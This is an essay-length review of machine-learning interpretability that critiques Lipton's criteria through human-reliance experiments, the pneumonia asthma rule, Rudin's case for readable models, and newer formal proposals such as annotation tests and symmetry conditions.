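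When allocators felt very uncertain, they accepted the machine-learning model's recommendations more often and performed better with it. Overruling the simple average led to more frequent stockouts, fewer sales and less revenue. After interviewing 14 people at the company, the researchers named the problem "overconfident troubleshooting". Employees rejected recommendations because they overestimated how well they understood the process.

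It is easy to see how a simple formula invites this. Suppose a store sold 10, 20 and then 30 bags in the last three weeks, and the formula gives the latest week a weight of 0.5 and the earlier ones 0.3 and 0.2. It recommends

0.5 × 30 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 23

An allocator who can see that the 30 dominates the sum may decide that last week was a fluke and send 15. This is sometimes right, but people can nearly always find a reason to discount a number, and the allocator couldn't do this to the 30 if the sum were hidden.

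The study doesn't isolate the effect of interpretability, though. The two models used different data, although the researchers describe their performance as similar. The allocators also knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the machine-learning model. Brown quotes the researchers as attributing the higher acceptance to this involvement combined with a model whose workings nobody could inspect. A company that involved its staff in developing a simple formula might have got a different result.

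The allocators at Tapestry overruled good recommendations, while the Mechanical Turk workers accepted a bad one for the unusual apartments. So we can't say that visible models generally make people rely on them too much or too little. In both cases, people may have treated their understanding of the formula as evidence about whether its output was right.

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, surveyed people who had experience with the subject matter but not with the models. They asked 168 people in school education about models that flag students at risk of failing, and 168 people in real estate about models that flag expensive houses for tax inspection. Each person worked with one interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear formula, and one black box, a random forest with or without a post-hoc explanation.

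Both groups found the interpretable models significantly more confusing. On average, they were no better at predicting these models' output, though in the housing survey they predicted the tree's output significantly better than that of the random forest without an explanation. Participants did worst with trees when they had to name the most important feature. Of the 76 people who saw the tree in the housing survey, 30 chose one feature, 24 another and 20 a third, so at most 30 can have been right. Bell and colleagues found that people often picked the feature at the root.

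This last question puts trees at a disadvantage. As the loan rule showed, reordering a tree's questions can change the importance scores without changing any decision, so the diagram may give readers no good basis for the right answer. All participants had also received a summary of the features' importance, so people with the black box could answer without looking inside it. Although Bell and colleagues set their questions in a policy context, participants did not have to decide which student to tutor or which house to inspect. Their survey is better evidence that tree diagrams confuse people than that black boxes lead to equally good decisions.

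*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a randomised trial in a more realistic setting, the courts. It tested the Public Safety Assessment, which scores an arrested person's risk of missing a court date or committing a new crime. A fixed formula then combines the scores with other information and recommends whether to require cash bail. The researchers gave this material to a judge in randomly selected cases.

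Such a trial involves real decisions by an expert, but it measures the effect of receiving a score, not of being able to see how the score works. The later analyses have the same limitation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) explains how to compare the judge's decisions with those the formula would make alone, and *Triage Score* (2026) compares people alone, people with the system, and the system alone. To isolate the effect of transparency, a trial would also need cases in which the judge receives the same recommendation without the scores and formula behind it.

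### Is the display at fault?

A defender of the three criteria can object that every group in the apartment experiments used a linear model. The two-feature formula was equally simulatable whether the researchers showed it or hid it. On this view, the experiments are about what to show users, and a poor display doesn't justify choosing a neural network.

I think this objection is right about what the experiments compared, but it weakens the case for relying on the criteria. If people make better or worse decisions with the same model depending on its display, a designer can't tell how well people will use the model just from knowing that it meets the criteria. The designer still has to test the display with the people who will work with it.

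*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (2026) provides some evidence about what such a display should contain. In its experiments, people predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. They tended to blend their own forecast with the algorithm's, regardless of what they knew that it didn't take into account, and this raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. Telling them which features the algorithm used cut the error by 25%, even when the algorithm was otherwise a black box. Training them to depart from its forecast only on the basis of their private information cut the error by 34%.

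A list of features can help so much because it lets people work out whether an algorithm already accounts for something they know. Suppose an algorithm forecasts sales of 100 coats. The shop's manager knows that a street festival will bring in 30 extra sales, and her own forecast, including the festival, is 110. Averaging the two forecasts would give 105. But if the algorithm has no data on festivals and is otherwise reliable, she should add the 30 and predict 130. If it already includes the festival, she should leave the forecast at 100. She needs to know the algorithm's inputs to choose between these, but not its weights.

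This result supports transparency, but only a small part of what Lipton's criteria require. A list of recognisable inputs contributes to decomposability but not to simulatability. The list would also have helped with the three-bathroom apartment. The two-feature formula doesn't include bedrooms, so a buyer who notices that the apartment has only one has a good reason to depart from the formula's price.

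Another option is to show less about the case. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, theoretically analyse algorithms that pick out a few features of each case for a person with limited attention, and they identify a difficulty. If a system shows a doctor the two most abnormal of forty test results, a sophisticated doctor infers that the other 38 were less abnormal, while a naive one learns nothing about them. The best choice of features to highlight may therefore depend on whether the reader makes this inference. The apartment warning avoided this problem by stating explicitly that the combination was unusual.

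Poursabzi-Sangdeh and Wortman Vaughan similarly suggest warning people about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate first, and hiding the weights until someone asks for them. Their experiments directly support the warning. Support for asking first is weaker, because the third experiment also stopped asking people to guess the model's output. They didn't test showing the weights on request.

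### Checking a model before people rely on it

Visible weights help more clearly when someone examines the model in advance. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and Wortman Vaughan could see that the formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom when everything else stays the same, so they knew it would give an absurd price to an apartment with many bathrooms and little else. They point out that such cases would have been harder to find with a black box.

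The participants saw the same formula as the researchers but had a different task. They had to judge one apartment after another, while the researchers could look for apartments on which the formula would fail. An auditor can also look for such failures. Once she finds a fault, she can have it corrected or add a warning, which helps users even if they never see the weights.

A simple warning for apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms flags all three odd apartments used in the experiments, but it also flags three ordinary studios, which have one bathroom and no separate bedroom. Also requiring at least two bathrooms removes these false alarms.

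Reading the weights doesn't reveal every serious error, either. One ordinary apartment in the test had three bedrooms, two bathrooms and 1,530 square feet. The two-feature formula priced it at $1,970,000, which was $560,000 too low. This error is larger in dollars than the one on the real two-bathroom apartment, though a much smaller share of the price. The weights don't look wrong for this apartment, so an auditor would find the error only by comparing predictions with actual sales, which she can do equally well with a black box.

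The evidence that reading a model helps people check it comes mostly from demonstrations like this one. In another, Wong and colleagues found a reversed bias in a text classifier by reading its sparse last layer. In both cases, researchers who knew the model well found the fault. A controlled experiment would give two groups of auditors the same faulty model, let one group read it and the other only query it, and count the faults each found in the same time. None of the experiments described here made that comparison, so they don't show how large the advantage is for an ordinary auditor.

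### Contesting an outcome

Someone who contests a decision may claim that the facts on file are wrong, that someone applied the model incorrectly, or that the model itself is unreasonable. Suppose a city taxes homes on the value given by the two-feature formula, and a clerk records three bathrooms for a 726-square-foot apartment that has one. With the formula, the owner can calculate that the mistake raised her valuation from $816,000 to $1,516,000. She could learn the same thing from a black box if the city let her correct the entry and rerun the model.

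The formula matters more if the apartment really has three bathrooms. The owner can then object that $350,000 per bathroom makes no sense for a one-bedroom home, and cite the sale of the two-bathroom apartment for $649,000 as evidence. Without the formula, she could still argue that her valuation is too high, but she would find it harder to show why, or to show that other owners have the same problem.

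This argument rests on what a person needs in order to contest a decision, and the experiments support it only indirectly. None of the participants in the studies described here had to appeal against a decision. In the closest task, Piltaver's respondents said what would have to change for a tree to classify an animal differently, but they had practised this and had nothing at stake.

An experiment on appeals would have to count both the wrong decisions people get reversed and the correct decisions they contest unsuccessfully. One reason to count the second is that the allocators at Tapestry, who could see how the simple formula worked, often objected to recommendations they should have accepted.

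## Is a model that meets the criteria thereby understood?

The allocators at Tapestry overestimated how well they understood a weighted average of three numbers. Anyone can calculate such an average, and each input is one week's sales, so the model is both simulatable and decomposable. If meeting these criteria were the same as being understood, the allocators would have had little room to overestimate their understanding. There are several possible explanations for what was missing. Some people instead accept that the criteria bring some understanding but question whether we need it.

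### Carrying out the steps

A cashier can check a card number by doubling every second digit, starting with the second-to-last, and adding up all the digits that result. If the total isn't a multiple of ten, the number is wrong. The cashier could do this for years without knowing why the method catches every mistake in a single digit.

Simulating a model isn't enough to understand it if two premises are true. The first is that understanding why a model gave an output requires being able to say what would have changed it. The second is that a person can carry out every step of a calculation without being able to say this.

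*The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2020) supports the first premise with the example of someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the planet. This person knows why the planet is warming but can't say what would happen if all human activity stopped or a huge volcano erupted. Páez concludes that understanding one event requires some grasp of the larger system it belongs to, just as understanding one of a model's decisions requires some grasp of the model.

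Slack's experiment gives the second premise only modest support. Of the 556 people who simulated the small neural network correctly, 337 (61%) also gave the right output after a small change to the input, compared with 83% for trees. Guessing would score 50%, so many people seem to have done the sums without seeing what the change would do, although some of the 556 had probably guessed the first answer too. If we correct for guessing as before, about 82% of those who worked out the network's output got the second answer right, compared with about 97% for trees.

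A defender of simulatability can also reply that anyone who can run a model can find out what would change its output by running it again on different inputs. This works for the loan rule, where four runs cover every possible applicant. But a model with 20 yes-or-no features has 1,048,576 possible inputs, and at ten seconds each, a person would need about 121 days of continuous work to run them all. With more than a handful of features, then, a person needs to know how the model's parts work together.

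Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, makes a similar point against Lipton. A huge program may have one very short path, such as an input that immediately produces an error message, but a person's ability to follow that path wouldn't make the program transparent. Creel allows that Lipton may have meant every path, but argues that a person needs to know how the parts are related to find all the paths. Creel therefore thinks transparency is better defined as this knowledge than as the ability to follow the paths.

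Creel calls it structural transparency and distinguishes it from two other kinds. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, and run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on particular hardware with particular data. Someone can have any one of these without the others.

None of the tree's 49 questions revealed that the lender was comparing income with spending. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which is about neural networks, judges explanations by how much they compress and whether the understanding they give generalises. By this standard, "approve if income exceeds spending" explains the tree better than its own 49 questions do, even though this rule gives a different answer from the tree for 1% of applicants.

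The argument therefore succeeds against the practical version of simulatability, which requires only that a person can step through the calculations. It may fail against Lipton's stricter version, in which a person contemplates the whole model at once, if contemplating the model includes seeing how its parts combine. But forward simulation, the usual test, doesn't measure whether a person sees how the parts combine.

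How a reader works out the effect of a changed answer also differs between model families. In *ML Interpretability*, Räz (2022) examined linear models, decision trees and some of their generalisations, and found that they are interpretable in different ways, each of which can be described clearly. For example, a single weight in a linear score gives the effect of a change for every applicant, whereas in a tree the reader has to follow the branch that the changed answer leads to.

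### Answering a why-question

Suppose the lender refuses an applicant who has missed a payment and has no guarantor. If she asks why it approved her brother, who also missed a payment, the answer is that he has a guarantor. If she asks why it approved her neighbour, who has no guarantor either, the answer is that the neighbour never missed a payment. The trace of her own case is the same for both questions, and answering either one requires comparing it with another case.

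Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, draw on a review of research in philosophy and psychology to argue that in everyday explanation, people ask why one thing happened instead of another, expect one or two causes instead of all of them, and settle what is relevant in conversation. A full trace does not provide this contrast, select among the causes or settle what is relevant. It may even include facts that made no difference, such as redundant conditions on tree paths.

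It doesn't follow that someone with a readable model lacks an explanation, because the model contains what is needed to construct one. Take the invented score from earlier:

score = 20 + 0.5 × income in thousands − 8 × late payments

Suppose the lender approves applicants at 30 points. Ana, with an income of 40,000 and two late payments, gets 24 points. Ben, with 50,000 and one late payment, gets 37. Of Ben's 13-point lead, 5 points come from his higher income and 8 from having one fewer late payment. With Ben's income, Ana would still have only 29 points, but with one fewer late payment she would have 32. So the late payment is the better answer to her question, and anyone who has the formula can find it in a minute.

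Páez warns against equating contrastive explanations with counterfactual ones. A contrastive explanation states facts, such as "You have two late payments and Ben has one." A counterfactual explanation describes a situation that didn't occur, such as "With one late payment, you would have been approved." Ana may want the first to judge whether the lender treated her fairly and the second to plan her next application.

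Mittelstadt and colleagues were criticising simplified models that approximate a black box, not readable models. They call these approximations a "do it yourself kit" for explanations, which can mislead users who don't know where the approximation fails. A complete readable model is a better kit because it has no such limits, but the user still has to construct the explanations.

Having the formula also helps when the people giving and receiving an explanation have different interests. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that whoever gives an explanation can choose it to discourage questions. A lender that wants to avoid a dispute about late payments could compare Ana with someone who has the same payment record and a much higher income. If Ana has the formula, she can choose the comparison herself.

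### The asthma rule

Understanding a model also differs from understanding the world it describes. The best-known example, which Lipton retold, is a model that rated asthma patients as low-risk. The original account, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, supports both sides of the argument.

In the mid-1990s, researchers in the United States tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived.

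The researchers also tried a method that learns readable rules, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma directly to intensive care, and this aggressive treatment explains the pattern.

A person can read the rule, apply it and see exactly how it affects a prediction, and still be badly wrong about asthma, because the rule leaves out intensive care. This case supports the argument that a model can meet the criteria without giving its reader an understanding of the disease.

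*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) generalises the point: even simple models have no single correct interpretation unless one knows the causal structure of the data. Some features get a weight only because they cancel errors in another feature. Suppose a clinic records how much patients weigh with their clothes on, and how much the clothes weigh. The best linear model is

body weight = clothed weight − clothing weight

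Clothing has a coefficient of −1, although heavier clothes don't make anyone lighter. We can see why because we know how the clinic produced the numbers. In a pneumonia model, perhaps no one can explain every feature's coefficient this way.

*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) gives a reason to expect such difficulties. In many traditional scientific models, each part stands for something in the phenomenon, but the parts of a machine-learning model generally need not. Lipton's decomposability requires only that each part have an intuitive explanation. "Asthma lowers the risk" is easy to grasp, which makes readers more likely to mistake it for a fact about asthma.

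The case also shows how readability helps people find and correct a model's errors. The researchers noticed the asthma rule because they could read it, and reasoned that the neural networks had surely learned the same pattern. They could have repaired the networks, for instance by removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthma patients, but they decided against using them because they couldn't tell what else needed repair. A network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, if pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had learned the asthma pattern too, because they could correct it by changing one weight.

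Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with ten interaction terms to records of 14,199 patients from the same project. In its 56 graphs, asthma again lowers the predicted risk of death, and so do chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that patients with lung disease or past chest pain also received earlier or more aggressive care, but say that someone would have to investigate before editing the graphs. Confirming that explanation requires knowledge of hospital care that the graphs do not contain.

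Whether the asthma rule is a fault depends on what the model is for. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) describes the unedited model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before it guides treatment. Asthma patients do fare better under the care they actually receive, which is what an insurer wants to know about, but a doctor deciding whom to admit needs to know how patients would fare without that care.

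None of Lipton's criteria covers the missing fact about intensive care. Creel's run transparency comes closer, because it includes the data a program uses. Creel's example is a score that uses past arrests to estimate the risk of reoffending. If the police arrest members of one group more often for the same crimes, the bias is in the data, and nobody can find it by studying the algorithm or the code.

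### People aren't transparent either

Lipton's remark that people meet none of the three criteria can also serve as an objection to the criteria. Nobody can step through a loan officer's thoughts, say what each brain cell contributes, or prove that training loan officers always produces the same judgement, yet we let loan officers decide. If we shouldn't demand more of a model than of the person it replaces, it isn't fair to require models to meet the criteria.

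People explain their decisions, but Lipton notes that the process behind a decision may differ from the one behind its explanation. He classifies human explanations as post-hoc. They can also be dishonest. He cites reports that American colleges attributed admissions decisions to qualities such as leadership when the real reasons were racial or gender discrimination.

This example weakens the argument it is part of. If opaque human judgement let colleges hide discrimination, it is a poor standard for machines. We accept it from people because there is no alternative, but a lender can use a scoring formula that anyone can check.

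We also have other ways of controlling people. A manager can question a loan officer, tell her about a fact she overlooked, and dismiss her if she keeps making bad decisions. People's mistakes are also mostly familiar. Few doctors, for example, would conclude that asthma protects patients with pneumonia. And if a lender employs 200 loan officers, one officer's odd belief affects only her own customers, while a fault in a model they all use can affect every customer.

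The comparison with people is most persuasive when making a model readable makes it less effective. Lipton warns that developing transparent models to win doctors' trust could conflict with the longer-term aim of better health care. If a tested but unreadable model saved more patients than a readable one, a hospital would need a strong reason to reject it. The objection that we can't see how it works would apply equally to the hospital's best surgeon. But this argument is about what we should require before using a model, and it gives no reason to think that a model that meets the criteria is poorly understood.

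### Solving the problem directly

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that we want interpretability for the sake of other goals, such as safety or fairness, and that we can often achieve those goals directly, without reading the model. Her argument challenges the need for the criteria in a different way from the comparison with people.

Many writers accept the first premise. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, for example, treats opacity in medical models as a problem insofar as it threatens a model's ability to work beyond the data it was built from or doctors' ability to make good decisions with it. A hospital can check both directly by testing the model on patients from other hospitals and comparing doctors' decisions with and without it.

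A lender worried that it wrongly refuses one group more often than another can likewise count these errors in each group, if it has reliable records of who would have repaid. Reading the formula is a poor substitute for this count. Lipton also thought training objectives that capture more of what we care about could reduce the demand for interpretation, though he doubted this would work for fairness, which people struggle to define.

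The pneumonia study is a harder test. Its researchers knew several ways to fix the asthma problem but still rejected the networks, because those fixes only work on problems that have already been identified. The most direct check would be to randomize patients' treatment and compare death rates, which would usually be unethical.

A defender of Krishnan's view could answer that one can find the asthma pattern without reading the network, by switching asthma on and off in each patient's record and checking whether adding it lowers the predicted risk. The dataset has 46 features, so testing each one this way is easy. But a network can also combine features, and there are 1,035 pairs and 15,180 groups of three. The additive model has no patterns beyond those in its 56 graphs, so someone who has read all of them knows there are no others.

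Krishnan's argument is therefore strongest for problems that people can name and measure in advance. Reading the model is more useful for discovering problems, if the reader can recognise them. A reader who didn't know that asthma is dangerous for pneumonia patients would have seen nothing wrong with the asthma graph.

### Rudin's defence

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for readable models. It treats an explanation of a black box as a second model that reproduces most of the black box's predictions. If the explanation reproduced all of them, we could use it instead of the black box. So it must be wrong somewhere, and the person who receives it can't tell where. A readable model avoids this problem because it doesn't need a second model to explain it.

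Matching a black box's predictions isn't enough to explain it either. Suppose a black box predicts reoffending from age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race. A second model could match it well by using race, and anyone who used that model as an explanation would wrongly tell black defendants that the court considers them dangerous because of their race. Rudin suspects that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use, when it fitted a linear model to the tool's scores and concluded that they depended on race.

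Rudin also denies that readable models are generally less accurate when the data consist of meaningful features. Her main example is a set of three rules that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County in Florida, the rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

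Having fewer factors also means fewer slips. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one mistake among 130 is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73%

With three entries it is about 3%. A judge can also see at once that the three rules don't include the seriousness of the current charge. Neither does COMPAS, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this.

The results of Caruana and colleagues mostly support Rudin on accuracy. Their additive model had an AUC of 0.857 on the pneumonia data, against 0.846 for random forests, and it matched the best unreadable model on a much larger dataset about hospital readmissions. But in the 1990s, researchers on the same project had to choose between a neural network with an AUC of 0.86 and a logistic regression with 0.77. Whether choosing a readable model means losing accuracy depends on which readable models exist and how much effort people put into building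 them. Rudin concedes that this effort can be considerable, but argues that a flawed model in a court or hospital would be worse. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lists the search for the best sparse trees among ten open technical challenges.

Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong is too strong if it covers everything people call an explanation. For example, "You would get this loan whatever your payment record, because you have a guarantor" is much shorter than the lender's model and exactly true of it. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that counterfactuals can be exact for black boxes too. Rudin objects that the smallest change that reverses a decision may not be the relevant one for a particular person. This is a fair criticism, but it concerns the explanation's relevance rather than its accuracy.

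Páez goes further, arguing that an explanation can be useful because it is inaccurate. A subway map, for example, distorts distances so that passengers can find their way. Rudin could reply that passengers know the map isn't to scale, while a defendant doesn't know which parts of an explanation to distrust. Páez partly agrees, since he requires the limits of simplified models to be made clear.

Faithfulness alone can't explain why readable models are better, however. Sheh and Monteath point out that one could print all the weights and activations of a neural network, or the contents of a computer's memory after every instruction. The printout would be perfectly faithful but almost always useless. Rudin's case therefore depends on the other half of her proposal, restricting the model to a form that suits its users and their field. She says no single definition of interpretability can fit every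 field.

Such restrictions can also help with the asthma problem. Doctors could require that the predicted risk never falls when a patient has asthma, and training would then fit the data within that limit. This builds knowledge of the world into the model before anyone reads it, but only the facts the doctors think to include. They can add others after seeing the graphs.

A model's readable form doesn't help people who never see it. Rudin infers from the documentation of COMPAS that the model would be readable if its owner published it. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) includes access in its account of interpretability. It argues that to understand a model's structure fully, people also need to be able to query it, see its code and parameters, read how its developers trained it, and train it again.

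### Which criterion each objection touches

These objections don't apply equally to the three criteria. The asthma rule, for instance, is not a problem for simulatability, since a doctor can calculate the predicted risk correctly whatever the reason for the pattern. It is a serious problem for decomposability, although decomposability also allowed the researchers to find and correct the rule.

| Objection | Simulatability | Decomposability | Algorithmic transparency |
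|---|---|---|---|
| People can carry out steps without insight | Defeats the step-by-step version | Knowing each part doesn't show how the parts combine | Not affected |
| Why-questions need a contrast | One trace lacks the comparison | Separate contributions help to supply it | Not affected |
| The model may mislead about the world | Not affected | The natural reading of a part can be false | Training can reliably find a misleading weight |
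| People meet none of the criteria | Questions the demand | Questions the demand | Questions the demand |
| Direct solutions may be enough | Strong where outputs can be tested | Weaker, because reading can reveal unexpected faults | Weak for automated retraining, where a guarantee is itself a direct solution |

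## What has been proposed in place of the three criteria?

A reader can understand every question in a lender's decision tree and still not notice that the lender is comparing income with spending. Merry, Riddle and Warren try to prevent this by requiring developers to explain how a model's parts combine. Other researchers replace Lipton's descriptions with mathematical conditions or judge a model by what people can do with it.

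### A claim for every part and every combination

People still judge whether a model is explainable by "we know it when we see it", a standard that a regulator can't audit. To replace it, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, treat a model as a graph. Its nodes are inputs, calculations and outputs, and its links show where values go. The developer annotates pieces of the graph, stating what each piece does and giving evidence for the claim. The evidence can be a mathematical derivation or an experiment, such as removing the piece and seeing what changes, provided the intended audience accepts that kind of evidence.

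A model passes the test if someone can write a set of annotations that meets four conditions:

1. Every claim about a part is valid.
2. These claims together cover every node in the graph.
3. Wherever parts combine, a further claim with its own evidence explains how.
4. The topmost claim covers the whole model, from its inputs to its output.

The second condition is close to decomposability, but the third requires more than any of Lipton's criteria. If one part of a model calculates a risk from age and another calculates a risk from blood pressure, the reader still has to know whether the model adds or multiplies the two risks.

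The loan rule's score needs two claims about its parts, that a missed payment subtracts a point and that a guarantor adds one. The claim about how they combine is that everyone starts with one point, the effects add up, and the lender approves at one point or more. The four-line table of applicants is enough evidence for these claims. The neuron needs the same claims. For the tree, Merry and colleagues would write one claim for each path, such as "if the applicant missed a payment and has no guarantor, refuse", and then add that each applicant matches exactly one path. The rule passes in all three forms, so the test doesn't favour a model family here.

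### A heart-risk model in clinical use

Merry and colleagues applied their test to PREDICT, which about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use to estimate a patient's risk of cardiovascular disease over five years. It has separate equations for women and men, each with 12 predictors and three interaction terms:

risk = 1 − S^exp(η)

Here η is a weighted sum of the predictors, and S is the chance that a person with η = 0 has no such event in five years. S is 0.9832 for women and 0.9748 for men. A woman of average age, blood pressure and cholesterol, with none of the other risk factors, therefore has a risk of about 1.7%. Smoking multiplies exp(η) by 1.86 for women, which raises her risk to 1 − 0.9832^1.86, or about 3.1%.

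The researchers wrote 12 annotations for the predictors and four for groups of them: demographics, blood pressure and cholesterol, smoking and other illnesses, and medication. A final annotation describes η as the sum of the four groups and gives the formula for the risk. An AI tool produced the first draft, which the researchers checked by hand against the original publications. They conclude that PREDICT meets their criterion.

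However, the published explanation contains mistakes. It lists former smokers as having a 15–25% higher risk than people who never smoked, but the multipliers printed below as evidence are 1.09 for women and 1.08 for men, or 8–9%. It also counts one interaction twice. PREDICT gives blood pressure a smaller weight for people who take medication to lower it, and this adjustment appears in both the blood-pressure and medication annotations. As a result, adding up the groups as instructed gives an exp(η) about 10% too low for a man on medication whose blood pressure is 20 units above average.

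Both mistakes are easy to correct, so PREDICT may well be explainable even though this explanation of it is partly wrong. Merry and colleagues make the same distinction between a model that is *explainable* and one that someone has *explained*. The format puts each claim next to its evidence, so a reader with a calculator can find the error about smokers in a few seconds. But the researchers' own review missed it, so even a complete set of annotations needs an independent check.

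Another annotation goes beyond what its evidence can support. PREDICT assigns people on blood-pressure medication a 34–40% higher risk, other things being equal, and the annotation attributes this to doctors prescribing the drugs to people already at risk. This is very plausible, but the only evidence is the model's weights, which would be the same if the drugs did harm. The test doesn't require such an explanation anyway, only that claims about the model be true, so the asthma rule would pass. Merry and colleagues accept that a model can be explainable but wrong about the world.

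### Does the test exclude any large tree?

Merry and colleagues consider a regression with 10,000 features. Each weight is easy to explain, and it is true that the model adds up all 10,000 contributions, but they think this statement is too empty to explain anything to most audiences. A developer would first have to sort the features into meaningful groups, as the researchers did for PREDICT, and such groups may not exist for 10,000 arbitrary features.

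Merry and colleagues don't apply the same reasoning to trees. Every node of a tree lies on some path, so one claim per path covers them all, and "exactly one path matches any input" is true of every tree. A tree with 1,024 leaves therefore passes as easily as the loan tree. They allow that a tree fails if someone can't put a path into words, but one can always write down ten plain conditions joined by "and". If the claim that 10,000 contributions add up is too empty, so is the claim that one of 1,024 paths applies.

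The 50-leaf tree that compares income with spending also passes if its developer submits 50 true statements about paths. A much better explanation is that the tree approves everyone whose income exceeds their spending by more than 0.02 and refuses everyone whose spending exceeds their income by more than 0.02. One can verify this strip by strip. The test permits this explanation but doesn't require it.

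Only the requirement that the audience understand the explanation could exclude a large tree. Merry and colleagues define an explanation relative to an audience, a language and a purpose, and let the audience decide what is comprehensible. They compare this with medicine, where a patient can understand that a drug slows the heart while a pharmacologist checks the trials. But they wrote the PREDICT annotations for academics who know predictive models, and didn't test whether doctors or patients could follow them. They suggest that readers who accept the case study are themselves verifying it. Acceptance is weak evidence, though, when nobody has asked readers what they understood or whether they checked the numbers.

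### Sufficient but not necessary

Merry and colleagues state that a model that passes the test is explainable, but that a model that fails may still be explainable in some other way. This limit is sensible, but they don't keep to it. One of their formal definitions calls a model inherently explainable if *and only if* it has a complete set of annotations. They also propose that regulators approve models that pass and reject the others or limit them to research, which would make passing necessary in practice.

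Their argument about neural networks has a similar problem. A network with four inputs, two layers of 16 neurons and one output has 336 connections, and so 2³³⁶ (about 10¹⁰¹) sets of connections that might form a meaningful part. They conclude that finding the meaningful ones is intractable. But a linear model with 336 features also has 2³³⁶ sets of connections, and nobody needs to search them, because each weight is an obvious part. A dense network is harder to divide because every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, which leaves no obvious boundaries between parts. That is a good reason to expect the developer to struggle, but it doesn't prove that no explanation exists.

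### Translating before or after predicting

A more mathematical proposal starts from the idea of a symmetry, which is something that stays the same when something else changes. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, argue that earlier definitions, including Lipton's, give no formal way to test a model or to design one. Their central condition compares two routes from an input to an answer. One can run the model and translate its output into the user's terms, or translate the input into the user's terms and let the user predict. For a model that gives definite answers, the condition is

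τ_out(f(x)) = h(τ_in(x)) for every input x

where f is the model, h is the user's mental model of it, and the two τs are the translations.

For a loan applicant recorded as (1, 0), the model outputs 0, which translates to "refuse". Along the other route, (1, 0) translates to "missed a payment, no guarantor", and a user who knows the rule also says "refuse". The two routes also agree for the other three kinds of applicant, so the loan rule meets the condition for this user. It meets the condition whether it is written as a tree, a score or a neuron, because the condition depends only on inputs and outputs.

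This condition keeps the part of simulatability that forward simulation measures, which is whether a person can predict the model's outputs, but drops Lipton's requirement that the person step through the calculations. Popowski's participants met it wherever their predictions were right, though they never saw the algorithms. Barbiero and colleagues accordingly call the ability to predict outputs "essential (but not enough)" and add three more conditions.

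| Condition | In symbols | For the loan rule |
|---|---|---|
| A short summary of the input is enough for the prediction | f(x) = g(s(x)), where s(x) holds much less information than x | Of everything on the application form, only two facts matter |
| The model's terms mean what the user's terms mean | The cases where the model's term applies = the cases where the user's term applies | "Guarantor" is 1 for exactly the people whom the loan officer would say have one |
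| The function is of a kind the user can reason about | g belongs to H, the user's class of functions | The officer can reason with "and" and "not", or with points |

The summary makes the central condition practical to check. A form with 20 yes-or-no questions has over a million possible combinations of answers, but if only two answers matter, there are only four cases to compare. The condition on terms corresponds to the part of decomposability about inputs. It would fail if the "guarantor" column showed only that the box had been filled in, even with "none".

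The last condition makes interpretability depend on the user. Barbiero and colleagues imagine a student who can reason only with weighted sums and a researcher who can also handle sums that change slope. A model that responds when exactly one of two facts holds is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student. Both could understand the loan rule, because a weighted sum can represent it.

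### From four conditions to three

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), a second paper with the same lead author, reduces the conditions to three. Here c(z) denotes the values that the model gives a list of concepts in case z, such as how round or large an object is, and u(z) denotes the values a user would give them.

- Agreement on concepts: if u(z) < u(z′) for some concept, then c(z) < c(z′) for that concept. The model has to rank cases as the user does, but its numbers can be on a different scale.
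- Dependence on concepts only: if c(z) = c(z′) for every concept, then f(z) = f(z′).
- Tractable form: the output depends on the concepts through a function that the user can reason about. For a user who thinks in straight lines, f(c) = ½[f(c + δ) + f(c − δ)] for every δ.

We can test the last formula on the loan rule's score if we let "missed" count missed payments. Without a guarantor, the scores for one, two and three missed payments are 0, −1 and −2. The score for two is the average of the other two scores, as the formula requires. The decision does not satisfy the formula. With 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, applicants without a guarantor get 1 for no missed payments, 0 for one and 0 for two. The average of the first and last values is ½, but the middle value is 0. So a user who reasons linearly can follow the score, but must also understand thresholds to follow the decision.

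*The Standard Interpretable Model* treats both simulatability and decomposability as covered by tractable form, but tractable form guarantees neither. The sum of the unexplained columns "V17" and "V42" has a tractable form, but it isn't decomposable because it fails agreement on concepts. A sum of 10,000 concepts also satisfies the straight-line formula, but it is too large to simulate. To exclude it, one has to specify how many concepts the user can handle.

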